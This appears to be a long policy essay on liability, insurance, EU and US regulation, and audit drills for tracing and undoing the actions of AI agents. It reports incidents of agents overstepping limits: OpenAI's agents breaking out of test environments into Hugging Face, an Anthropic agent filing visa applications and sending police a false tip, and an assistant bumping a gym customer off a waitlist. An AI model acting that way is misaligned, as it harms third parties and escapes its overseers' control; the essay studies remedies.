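The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an argument by Christina Lee, also a law professor, that developers are "shadow principals", who keep influencing an agent after someone else has started using it. For example, a developer could set a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer, without the user knowing. Someone who hires a human buyer can demand loyalty, but Lee argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing similar duties on developers because developers fit none of agency law's existing categories. She would adapt those duties to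 cover developers.

Herbosch and Lee mostly discuss different duties. A developer can be liable in tort for a defective agent and still owe its users no loyalty. A shopper whose agent picks a chair that costs €40 more would struggle to use tort law, because her loss is purely financial and the agent worked as its developer intended. Lee's proposal would help her more than Herbosch's would.

It would do less for the architects, because their vendor wasn't disloyal. Their main obstacles are the limit in the contract and the rules on financial loss, which would also apply if ordinary software had deleted the drawings. Herbosch is therefore right that autonomy is not the main problem in their case, but his refinements to proof would not get them their €200,000. He also distinguishes people who choose to use an AI system from those who encounter it without a choice, such as hospital patients.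 The visitor had no choice about the gate, which supports giving her the stronger claim. The architects did choose their agent, but a five-person firm may have had no real chance to change the vendor's terms.

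## Changing liability and insurance rules

The architects' claim was weak mainly because the law gives little protection against purely financial loss. Other claims fail because the victim can't prove what happened, or because the company at fault has no money. A reform that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others. Most reformers also want to make companies more careful, which depends on how much a company saves by taking care.

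### When a worthwhile precaution doesn't pay

Suppose a company's agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing its customers a $1 million loss. A system that checks deletions costs $8,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm it prevents is:

(0.02 − 0.005) × $1,000,000 = $15,000

The system is therefore worth buying. But if the company has only $200,000, it can't lose more than that, and the system saves it much less:

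(0.02 − 0.005) × $200,000 = $3,000

The company skips the system, and its customers bear most of the risk. The table gives the company's average yearly cost, including the $8,000, under different rules. It assumes that a company with the system is never careless, and that insurance premiums cover only expected claims.

| Company and rule | Cost without the system | Cost with the system | Buys it? |
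|---|---|---|---|
| Has over $1 million and pays for every loss | $20,000 | $13,000 | Yes |
| Has $200,000 and pays for every loss | $4,000 | $9,000 | No |
| Has over $1 million and pays only if victims prove carelessness, which they manage one time in three | $6,700 | $8,000 | No |
| Has $200,000 and full insurance, with a lower premium for the system | $20,000 | $13,000 | Yes |
| Has $200,000 and full insurance, with the same premium for everyone | $20,000 | $28,000 | No |

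Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, solves the problem of proof in the third row. So does a reversed burden of proof, under which the company must show that it took care. Neither helps with the second row, because neither ensures that the company has enough money to pay.

Compulsory insurance helps there only if the insurer checks for the system and lowers the premium, and if the policy is large enough. A $300,000 policy would be too small. The premium would fall by $4,500 and the company would protect $3,000 of its own money, a total of $7,500, which is $500 less than the system costs.

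Another solution is to make a larger developer pay whatever the company can't. The developer would then face the other $800,000 of the loss, so the system would save it $12,000. The developer could build the system into its product or require customers to use it. This works less well when the developer doesn't control the precaution, such as the scope of the token at PocketOS. None of these rules helps when nobody can find the operator, or when the harm exceeds the combined money of everyone involved.

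### Strict liability for developers

*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares strict liability to the rule in many jurisdictions that tiger owners must pay for any injuries their tigers cause. According to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Gabriel Weil puts frontier AI development in the same class as keeping wild animals. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo predicts that US courts won't impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

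A model bill, meaning a draft that any US state could adopt, would impose it by statute. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on AI governance, covers developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. They would have to pay, regardless of fault, if one of their models:

- killed at least 100 people or seriously injured at least 500;
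- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure;
- caused more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Victims could recover their full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then claim a share from the others. Developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to customers. The bill exempts deployers, cloud hosts and users, although they remain liable under other laws.

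The $1 million loss is far below these thresholds, so the bill would change nothing in the table. The proposal in Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) could cover smaller harms because it would bring AI models under the states' existing product liability laws.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would make the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it jointly liable, whereas the institute exempts both. The choice makes no difference to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI developed, hosted and used the models. It matters more when a small company runs an agent on someone else's model.

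Even a very large developer can't pay for every disaster. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. For example, one in every thousand $1 million accidents of a certain kind might become a $10 billion disaster, and the developer might have only $2 billion. The $8 billion it couldn't pay comes to $8 million for each of the thousand accidents, so a court would award $9 million instead of $1 million. However, the one-in-a-thousand figure would be largely guesswork, and both sides would hire experts to dispute it.

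### Altman's idea and the American bills

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated a liability framework after the Hugging Face break-in. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico, reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Because this test depends on what a model can do, the framework could cover an attack that costs its victim $1 million. Its effect would depend on whether victims had to prove fault and whether the law capped their damages.

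OpenAI's formal programme is more cautious. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory safety requirements, independent assessments and incident reports, but proposes no liability rule.

In April, OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would protect developers from claims over "critical harms" if they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The political blog Crooks and Liars (2026) adds that these harms include ones a model causes by itself, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Anthropic was backing an opposing bill, according to Munis (2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

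If an agent broke into a payment network by itself and caused $2 billion of damage, SB 3444 and the model bill could lead to very different liability. A developer that had been careless but not reckless, and had published its reports, might owe nothing under SB 3444 but would owe the full amount under the model bill. SB 3444 would reward publishing reports, but it would give the developer no financial reason to take precautions that it would be careless, but not reckless, to skip.

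US Senator Josh Hawley wants to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. The AI LEAD Act, which he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees with Hawley but objects to people who use liability as an argument against regulation. The example of the company with $200,000 supports his objection. The company would not buy the checking system under either strict liability or negligence, but a regulator could require it to have one.

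Meanwhile, claimants have to use existing law. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was facing a suit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic had called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

### Useful agents and open models

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, fears that broad liability would leave only the largest developers in business. Its *A guide to crafting a liability regime* argues that other developers would offer fewer features to fewer people. Kahn adds that AI companies might move into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for customers' mistakes anyway may prefer to do the work itself and keep the profit.

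Higher prices can solve part of this problem. Suppose a developer charges $3,000 a year for an agent that saves the customer $20,000 and causes $5,000 of expected harm to other people. A developer liable for that harm can charge $8,000, and the customer still saves $12,000. If the agent saved the customer only $4,000, nobody would buy it at the new price, which is the right result because it does more harm than good. The objection is stronger when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the agent, as in Herbosch's example of a diagnostic agent.

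It is also stronger for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer charges nothing for a download, so it can't add the cost of liability to the price. It also can't see who is running the model or force them to install a fix. The model bill would still make the developer liable for five years after release for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one that a modified version causes.

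*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, replies that whoever deploys an open model remains liable. Victims would still have someone to sue, but it may be the company with $200,000. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between discouraging some free releases and leaving some victims unpaid. The bill's computing threshold would exempt small developers, which limits the damage to openness. If Lehane is right that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier, the bill would affect few of them for now.

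### The European directive

The European Union came close to adopting rules on proof. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. According to European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page on the proposal's history, Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's text was milder. Victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but it would have helped them in two ways:

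1. A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that it had broken the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.
2. A court could presume that the defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did. The fault had to break a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and it had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the system. The victim still had to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage.

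Suppose the owner of the car park had switched off a sensor that the gate's safety instructions required. The visitor would have to prove this, and that the closing gate broke her wrist. If it was excessively difficult to prove that switching off the sensor made the agent close the gate, the court would presume that it did. The owner could rebut this by showing that the agent would have closed the gate anyway.

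The proposed directive would have helped the architects much less. A filing agent is probably not a high-risk system, so they probably couldn't have used the disclosure rule. The directive also left the question of which losses qualify for compensation to existing law, so the German restrictions on claims for financial loss would have remained.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". According to Euronews (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament that countries implement directives differently and that the EU should fully implement its AI Act first. Differences in implementation are a reason to replace the directive with a regulation, which binds every country directly, rather than to have no rules at all. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete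 the EU's AI strategy* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, called for such a regulation.

Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, said the withdrawal would leave companies with 27 different national systems, according to Euronews (2025). In Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, a Liberal member replied that stakeholders knew of no case that existing law didn't cover. Euronews (2025) reported that the tech industry argued the new product liability directive already covered the problem. That is wrong for firms like the architects', which can't use the new directive at all.

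The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Parliament's legal affairs committee declined to challenge this in court that December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

The dispute returned after the break-ins of 2026. Stanciuc reports that the centrist parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split in a debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force.

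Kokalari has a point about timing, since nobody can yet say how much harm the full Act will prevent. But the Act lets regulators fine companies, which doesn't compensate victims. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is the most specific argument for a new law, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests and the product directive covers only products on the market. Reviving the 2022 text might not help much, because Hugging Face would still have to prove fault.

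The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Voss, of the centre-right group, among the members who see gaps in the law. Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act is enough.

### Records that hurt whoever keeps them

Liability can discourage companies from keeping records. If victims of careless companies win 60 cases in 100 when there is a log and 20 when there isn't, a careless company loses three times as many cases if it keeps one.

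The Commission's proposal would have corrected part of this. A court would not have presumed causation if the victim could get enough evidence from the defendant's logs and documents, so a company with good records would have avoided the presumption. But the penalty for withholding evidence would not have applied to a company that had never kept a log, and the same is true under the new product liability directive.

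Mandatory traceability would fix this if the law required certain records and courts presumed carelessness when those records were missing. The company without a log would then lose most of the 100 cases unless it could otherwise prove it had been careful. The list of required records should be short, perhaps the agent's identity, its tool calls and the authority for each call. Otherwise, small companies will lose cases over missing paperwork that would never have shown who was at fault. The presumption should be rebuttable because a careful company can lose its records in a fire.

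A duty to notify victims would help those who don't know whom to sue. Lehane wants developers to give prompt written notice when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information. But a developer can report only what it has noticed. Kahn writes that an Anthropic research agent tried to fill in US visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder, and that Anthropic seems to have found this in its logs only months later. The White House then ordered frontier companies to disclose such incidents immediately and to help repair the damage.

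### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay claims that a company can't, but some insurers are excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability cover. One of them excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for professional liability and claims against directors.

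The effect depends on the kind of loss. Standard general liability policies in the US already exclude electronic data from their definition of property, so they would rarely have paid for the architects' drawings. They are meant to cover injuries such as a broken wrist. But if the car park were in the US, its owner's policy had the new clause and the gate ran on a language model, the owner might have to pay the visitor without an insurer's help.

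A few specialists sell the missing cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. It assesses the model before insuring it. AIUC, an American startup, links cover for agents to repeated technical tests and an audit against its own standard.

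A buyer should check what triggers a policy's payment. A policy that pays only when an agent's average performance falls wouldn't cover one deleted database in 10,000 tasks if the agent is still as accurate as when the insurer tested it. The insurer needs to know what the agent is permitted to do and whether backups work, since these affect the size of a loss more than average accuracy does.

Compulsory insurance has had some support in Europe. Parliament suggested combining it with strict liability for certain AI systems, and the Commission promised in its proposal to review the idea after five years. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* quotes an aide to Voss who expected liability rules to make companies buy insurance. The aide didn't see this as a great burden because, by the Commission's count, 85 per cent of products and services sold in the EU are already insured.

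Agents are harder to insure than most products because many run on the same model. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a $1 million loss each year, an insurer can expect about 20 claims a year. If one faulty update affects them all, the insurer could get 1,000 claims in a day, worth $1 billion. An insurer can limit its exposure to each model, but then some companies may be unable to buy the cover the law requires.

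A compensation fund could pay when there is no insurer or no known defendant. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and insurers pay for it through a levy. A similar fund for agents would help someone whose attacker, like Crabby Rathbun's operator, left no name. But it would give companies little reason to be careful, because a levy that is the same for everyone works like the flat premium in the table.

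### Making the agent a legal person

Legal personhood would let an agent own property, make contracts and be sued, as a company can. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. The attraction is that a victim could sue the agent even if no human had done anything wrong.

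An agent that is a legal person can compensate victims only if it has money. An operator could give it $50,000, regularly take out the profits and let it run. If the agent then caused a $1 million loss, the victims would collect at most $50,000 and could not reach the operator's other assets. The law could require every agent to carry $1 million of insurance, but it could also require the operator to buy the same policy without making the agent a legal person. The Future of Life Institute's model bill rules out personhood altogether and bars developers from arguing that a model acted autonomously.

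The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues for the narrower step of placing legal duties on agents. One purpose is to make it easier to hold an agent's principal liable, as employers are for their employees. If an agent breached its own duty, the principal could be held liable for that breach even if every employee had taken care.

Giving AI agents legal duties but no property would therefore expose the people behind them to more claims, while giving agents personhood and a small bank account would shield those people. A state that wants to impose duties without granting personhood should be careful with the model bill's statement that an AI model "cannot bear legal responsibility", because a defendant could argue that something incapable of responsibility can't break a duty.

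## Checking whether an organisation can trace and undo

Unless someone checks what a company can do when its agent goes wrong, an insurer can't set a sensible premium and a court can't easily judge whether the company was careless. An auditor can start with the frameworks that governments have published, although their requirements differ and they include little guidance on how to test for them.

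### What the frameworks require

Singapore has the most detailed framework written specifically for agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, is voluntary. It reached version 1.5 in May and was updated in June. IMDA holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. It recommends a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity for each agent, failure records that nobody can delete, and a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. If no supervisor is reachable, the software should refuse the action.

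IMDA uses reversibility mainly to decide what precautions to take before an agent acts. It considers an agent riskier if its changes are hard to undo, and says a person should approve irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. Its advice on controls, testing and monitoring doesn't recommend checking whether the company can restore what an agent has changed. The tests it suggests before deployment check whether the agent completes its task accurately, follows policy, calls the right tools and copes with errors.

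The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses credit. An amending law known as the omnibus, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. For stand-alone systems they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028. From then on:

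- high-risk systems must log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs for at least six months;
- the company using the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- those people must be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Six months may be too short, since Anthropic seems to have found its research agent's attempted visa applications only months later. The duties also wouldn't have covered PocketOS, because a coding agent is probably not a high-risk system.

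The Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, a recruiter can change the rejection to an acceptance. But the employer may already have given the job to someone else, and the duty doesn't cover undoing that.

The main US federal text on agents is guidance that the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency issued in May 2026 with agencies from four allied countries. The Australian Signals Directorate published it as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026) lists accountability gaps among the risks. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes the most relevant passage, which advises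 "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". NIST is still planning its practical guide to agent identity.

The table adds an Australian standard for government agencies, because it contains the clearest requirement to reverse an agent's actions.

| Framework | Names an accountable party | Requires records | Requires a way to stop | Requires a way to reverse | Binding or voluntary |
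|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (IMDA) | The deploying organisation and its overseers | Yes, and nobody should be able to delete records of failures | Yes | No, but irreversible actions need approval | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider and the deployer, which must assign overseers | Automatic logs, kept for six months or more | Yes | Only for the system's outputs | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
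| US and allied guidance | Lists accountability gaps as a risk | Warns that a hijacked agent can look legitimate in the log | Human approval of high-impact actions | Advises putting reversibility before efficiency | Voluntary |
| Australian standard (Digital Transformation Agency) | Calls for human oversight | Logs must be secure | Kill switches | Rollback to the last known safe state | For government agencies |

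These texts only partly support the claim that governance has moved from the quality of outputs to attributable and reversible consequences. Attribution is well established in Singapore's framework and in the Act, through logs and named responsibilities. Reversal appears mostly as advice, and the one text here that will bind private companies applies it to outputs. Accuracy is also still first on IMDA's list of things to test, so governments appear to have added consequences to their concerns while still caring about output quality.

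### Duties to report incidents

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident at the latest, or within ten days if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. A provider that can quickly trace an incident to its system may therefore have to report it sooner than one that can't.

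The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This fits the earlier advice to copy the evidence before making repairs. It also gives a company a reason to report promptly if it wants to change its agent soon.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must already report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The omnibus did not postpone this separate duty. A voluntary code of practice allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, is narrower in that it counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably not have qualified on that ground.

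These duties require a company to tell a regulator that something has gone wrong and perhaps what it proposes to do, but not to show how much it restored. The White House order goes further because it directed frontier companies to help repair the damage as well as disclose such incidents.

### A drill with known answers

One test in Singapore's framework suggests how an auditor could measure recovery. Knovel, a consultancy, checked whether an agent at the property company CDL would reveal data to employees not authorised to see it. Knovel used seven accounts, covered four business areas, and asked indirect questions. For instance, it used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. It then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. The testers knew which information each account should get, so they could recognise a leak.

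A drill for tracing and undoing can also use known answers:

1. Make a test copy of the company's systems, with the same permissions, backups and delays as the live ones. Confirm from the outside that the copy can't reach anything real. Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be sealed and weren't.
2. Ask the company to declare which kinds of action it can restore.
3. Have an agent carry out a set of actions, and keep a sealed list of what it did, when, and on whose authority. Some actions should go through helper agents, and at least one should take place on a supplier's system.
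4. Have employees do ordinary work on top of the agent's changes.
5. Report a symptom to the staff on duty, as a customer would, without mentioning an agent. "Our bookings have disappeared" is enough.
6. Compare what the staff find and repair with the sealed list.

The auditor then takes four measurements.

| Measure | How to count it | A result that should not count as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Share traced | Actions linked to the right person, divided by all planted actions | A trace that ends at a department, another agent or a shared account |
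| Time to stop | From the first report until the receiving systems accept their last request from the agent or its helpers | Somebody pressing the stop button while helpers keep running |
| Share restored | Actions restored without loss, divided by all those declared restorable | An undo command that runs without an error message |
| Later work lost | Employees' later changes that are missing after the repair | A restored file that exactly matches the old copy |

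The first row is stricter than Singapore's framework, which allows an agent's identity to be linked to a supervising agent or a department. Tracing an agent to a department doesn't identify a person to call at night. The trace also needs a deadline, because tracing an agent after it has finished is too late to stop it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its agents a week after the break-in had ended.

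Suppose an auditor plants 40 actions in a copy of the furniture maker's systems. Staff trace 36 of them (90 per cent) to the right person. Three of the other four went through a shared account, and a software vendor holds the log of the fourth and takes nine days to send it.

The company had declared 30 of the 40 actions restorable, and it restores 24 of these (80 per cent) without loss. It cannot restore two of the remaining six because a backup job stopped running in the spring. It restores the other four, but the repair erases eleven changes that employees have made since. If the auditor had only compared the restored data with the original, those four would have counted as successes, giving a result of 28 out of 30, or 93 per cent.

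How long it takes to stop the agent depends on when the drill takes place. On a Tuesday morning, the staff stop it in four minutes. On a Saturday night, nobody with the necessary access answers for 95 minutes. An agent that sends an email every ten seconds would send 24 emails in the Tuesday drill and 570 in the Saturday one. The company's £2,000 daily cap limits what the agent can pay out in that time, but the company has no such limit on emails.

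### Why 90 and 80 don't make 85

The two results can't be usefully averaged or multiplied into the single score a board may want. The 90 per cent is a share of 40 actions and the 80 per cent is a share of 30, so neither their average, 85 per cent, nor their product, 72 per cent, is a share of any one set of actions.

It is possible to work out roughly how many actions the company both traced and restored. It restored 24, and at most four of these can be among the four it failed to trace:

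24 − 4 = 20 ≤ traced and restored ≤ 24

That is between 50 and 60 per cent of the 40 planted actions, well below either of the merged scores.

Even a correctly calculated joint figure would not show what needs fixing. A second company that traced 32 of 40 actions and restored 27 of 30 would average 85 per cent, the same as the furniture maker, but it should break up its shared accounts, whereas the furniture maker should repair its backups. Success at one task also cannot make up for failure at the other. If an agent has emailed a client list to a stranger, excellent backups are no help, and the company needs the trace to stop the agent before it sends another.

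An organisation can inflate the share restored by declaring fewer actions restorable. If the furniture maker had declared only the 24 actions it was sure it could restore, it would have scored 100 per cent for the same repairs. The auditor should report both 24 of the 30 actions declared restorable and 24 of all 40, and check that each of the ten declared unrestorable has some other control, such as an approval gate or a cap.

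Some of those ten may involve other people in ways the company hasn't considered. In August, an Australian's AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes early. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), it also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The gym's staff might have been able to put the customer back, but perhaps not before someone else took the place. An auditor could plant a similar action to test whether people can undo what the agent can't, and how quickly they must act.

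The percentages are also imprecise. With 30 attempts, a score of 80 per cent is consistent with a true rate of about 63 to 90 per cent, and even that range assumes that the planted actions are a random sample of what the agent does. They usually won't be, because a good auditor deliberately includes rare and dangerous actions. The scores also don't show how serious each failure was. For these reasons, it seems best to list each failure by name next to the scores.

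### How checks go wrong

A company can produce all the right documents without testing anything. The legal publisher Conventus Law advises companies to compare their deployments with Singapore's framework, assess the gaps, and update their policies and training. A company could follow this reasonable advice and still not know whether its stop switch works. A more practical step, recommended in one of IMDA's case studies on OpenClaw (the software behind Crabby Rathbun), is to attempt prohibited actions before deployment and see whether the agent's restrictions hold.

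Another case study shows how a written classification can go untested. Dayos, an automation company, lets an agent resolve 60 per cent of its internal IT requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. A reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. Dayos considers this safe because it classifies all of these actions as reversible. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but that doesn't undo the disclosure of anything the person read before the audit. A drill that planted a mistaken grant and had someone open a confidential file would test whether the company recognises that the disclosure remains after the access is withdrawn.

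Complete records may also be too long to read. IMDA acknowledges that companies have trouble extracting anything useful from the many logs agents produce. If a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, a person who spends five seconds on each would need about 139 hours to read one day's log. A simple check is to give the records to someone who didn't build the system and time how long they take to explain one action.

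Explaining an agent's action sometimes requires a second set of records. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, runs a payroll agent that sees only coded references to employees. Names and salaries stay in protected hardware, so the agent can't leak them. But an investigator who wants to know whose pay was wrong needs access to the protected data as well as the agent's log, and the company should arrange that access before an incident.

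A supplier may hold the evidence. IMDA recommends asking suppliers for a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier refuses, IMDA recommends looking for an alternative or giving the agent less to do. The pharmaceutical company MSD goes further and by default blocks agents built into outside software from acting beyond that software, which limits how many suppliers' logs an investigator has to combine. A log received during a drill is stronger evidence of access than a contractual promise of it. The nine days in the furniture maker's drill would also be a finding.

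Human reviewers are harder to check than software. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject an agent's requests and how long they take to decide, since few rejections and quick decisions may mean that they approve everything. The same pattern could equally mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. To find out which, the auditor can plant requests that a reviewer should refuse, both early and late in a shift, because reviewers may become less careful as they tire of approving requests.

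The auditor should also ask the named person to stop the agent while someone watches. If the named person has to call a colleague for the password, they don't have in practice the authority the company's documents give them. The same is true of a manager who has the password but is the only one on call for a hundred agents.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has faced two of these problems itself. Until August 2026 it lacked access to evidence, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described how it depended on companies volunteering to let it examine their models. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

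The other problem is that the unit using these powers has few staff. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the number at 36. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the first requests for information went to more than 30 companies. The unit therefore has roughly one person per company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the office.

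Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Commission vice-president Virkkunen said the requests dealt with issues such as security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but she didn't mention repairing the damage.

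The Commission had not begun formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people interviewed by Bloomberg, who said the Commission was preparing proceedings and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

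Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. The people Bloomberg interviewed thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to test their models in sealed environments, so they can argue that the exemption still applies. The Commission could reply that the tests became real-world tests once the agents reached other people's systems. The exemption would also be harder to claim for any model that was already on sale during testing.
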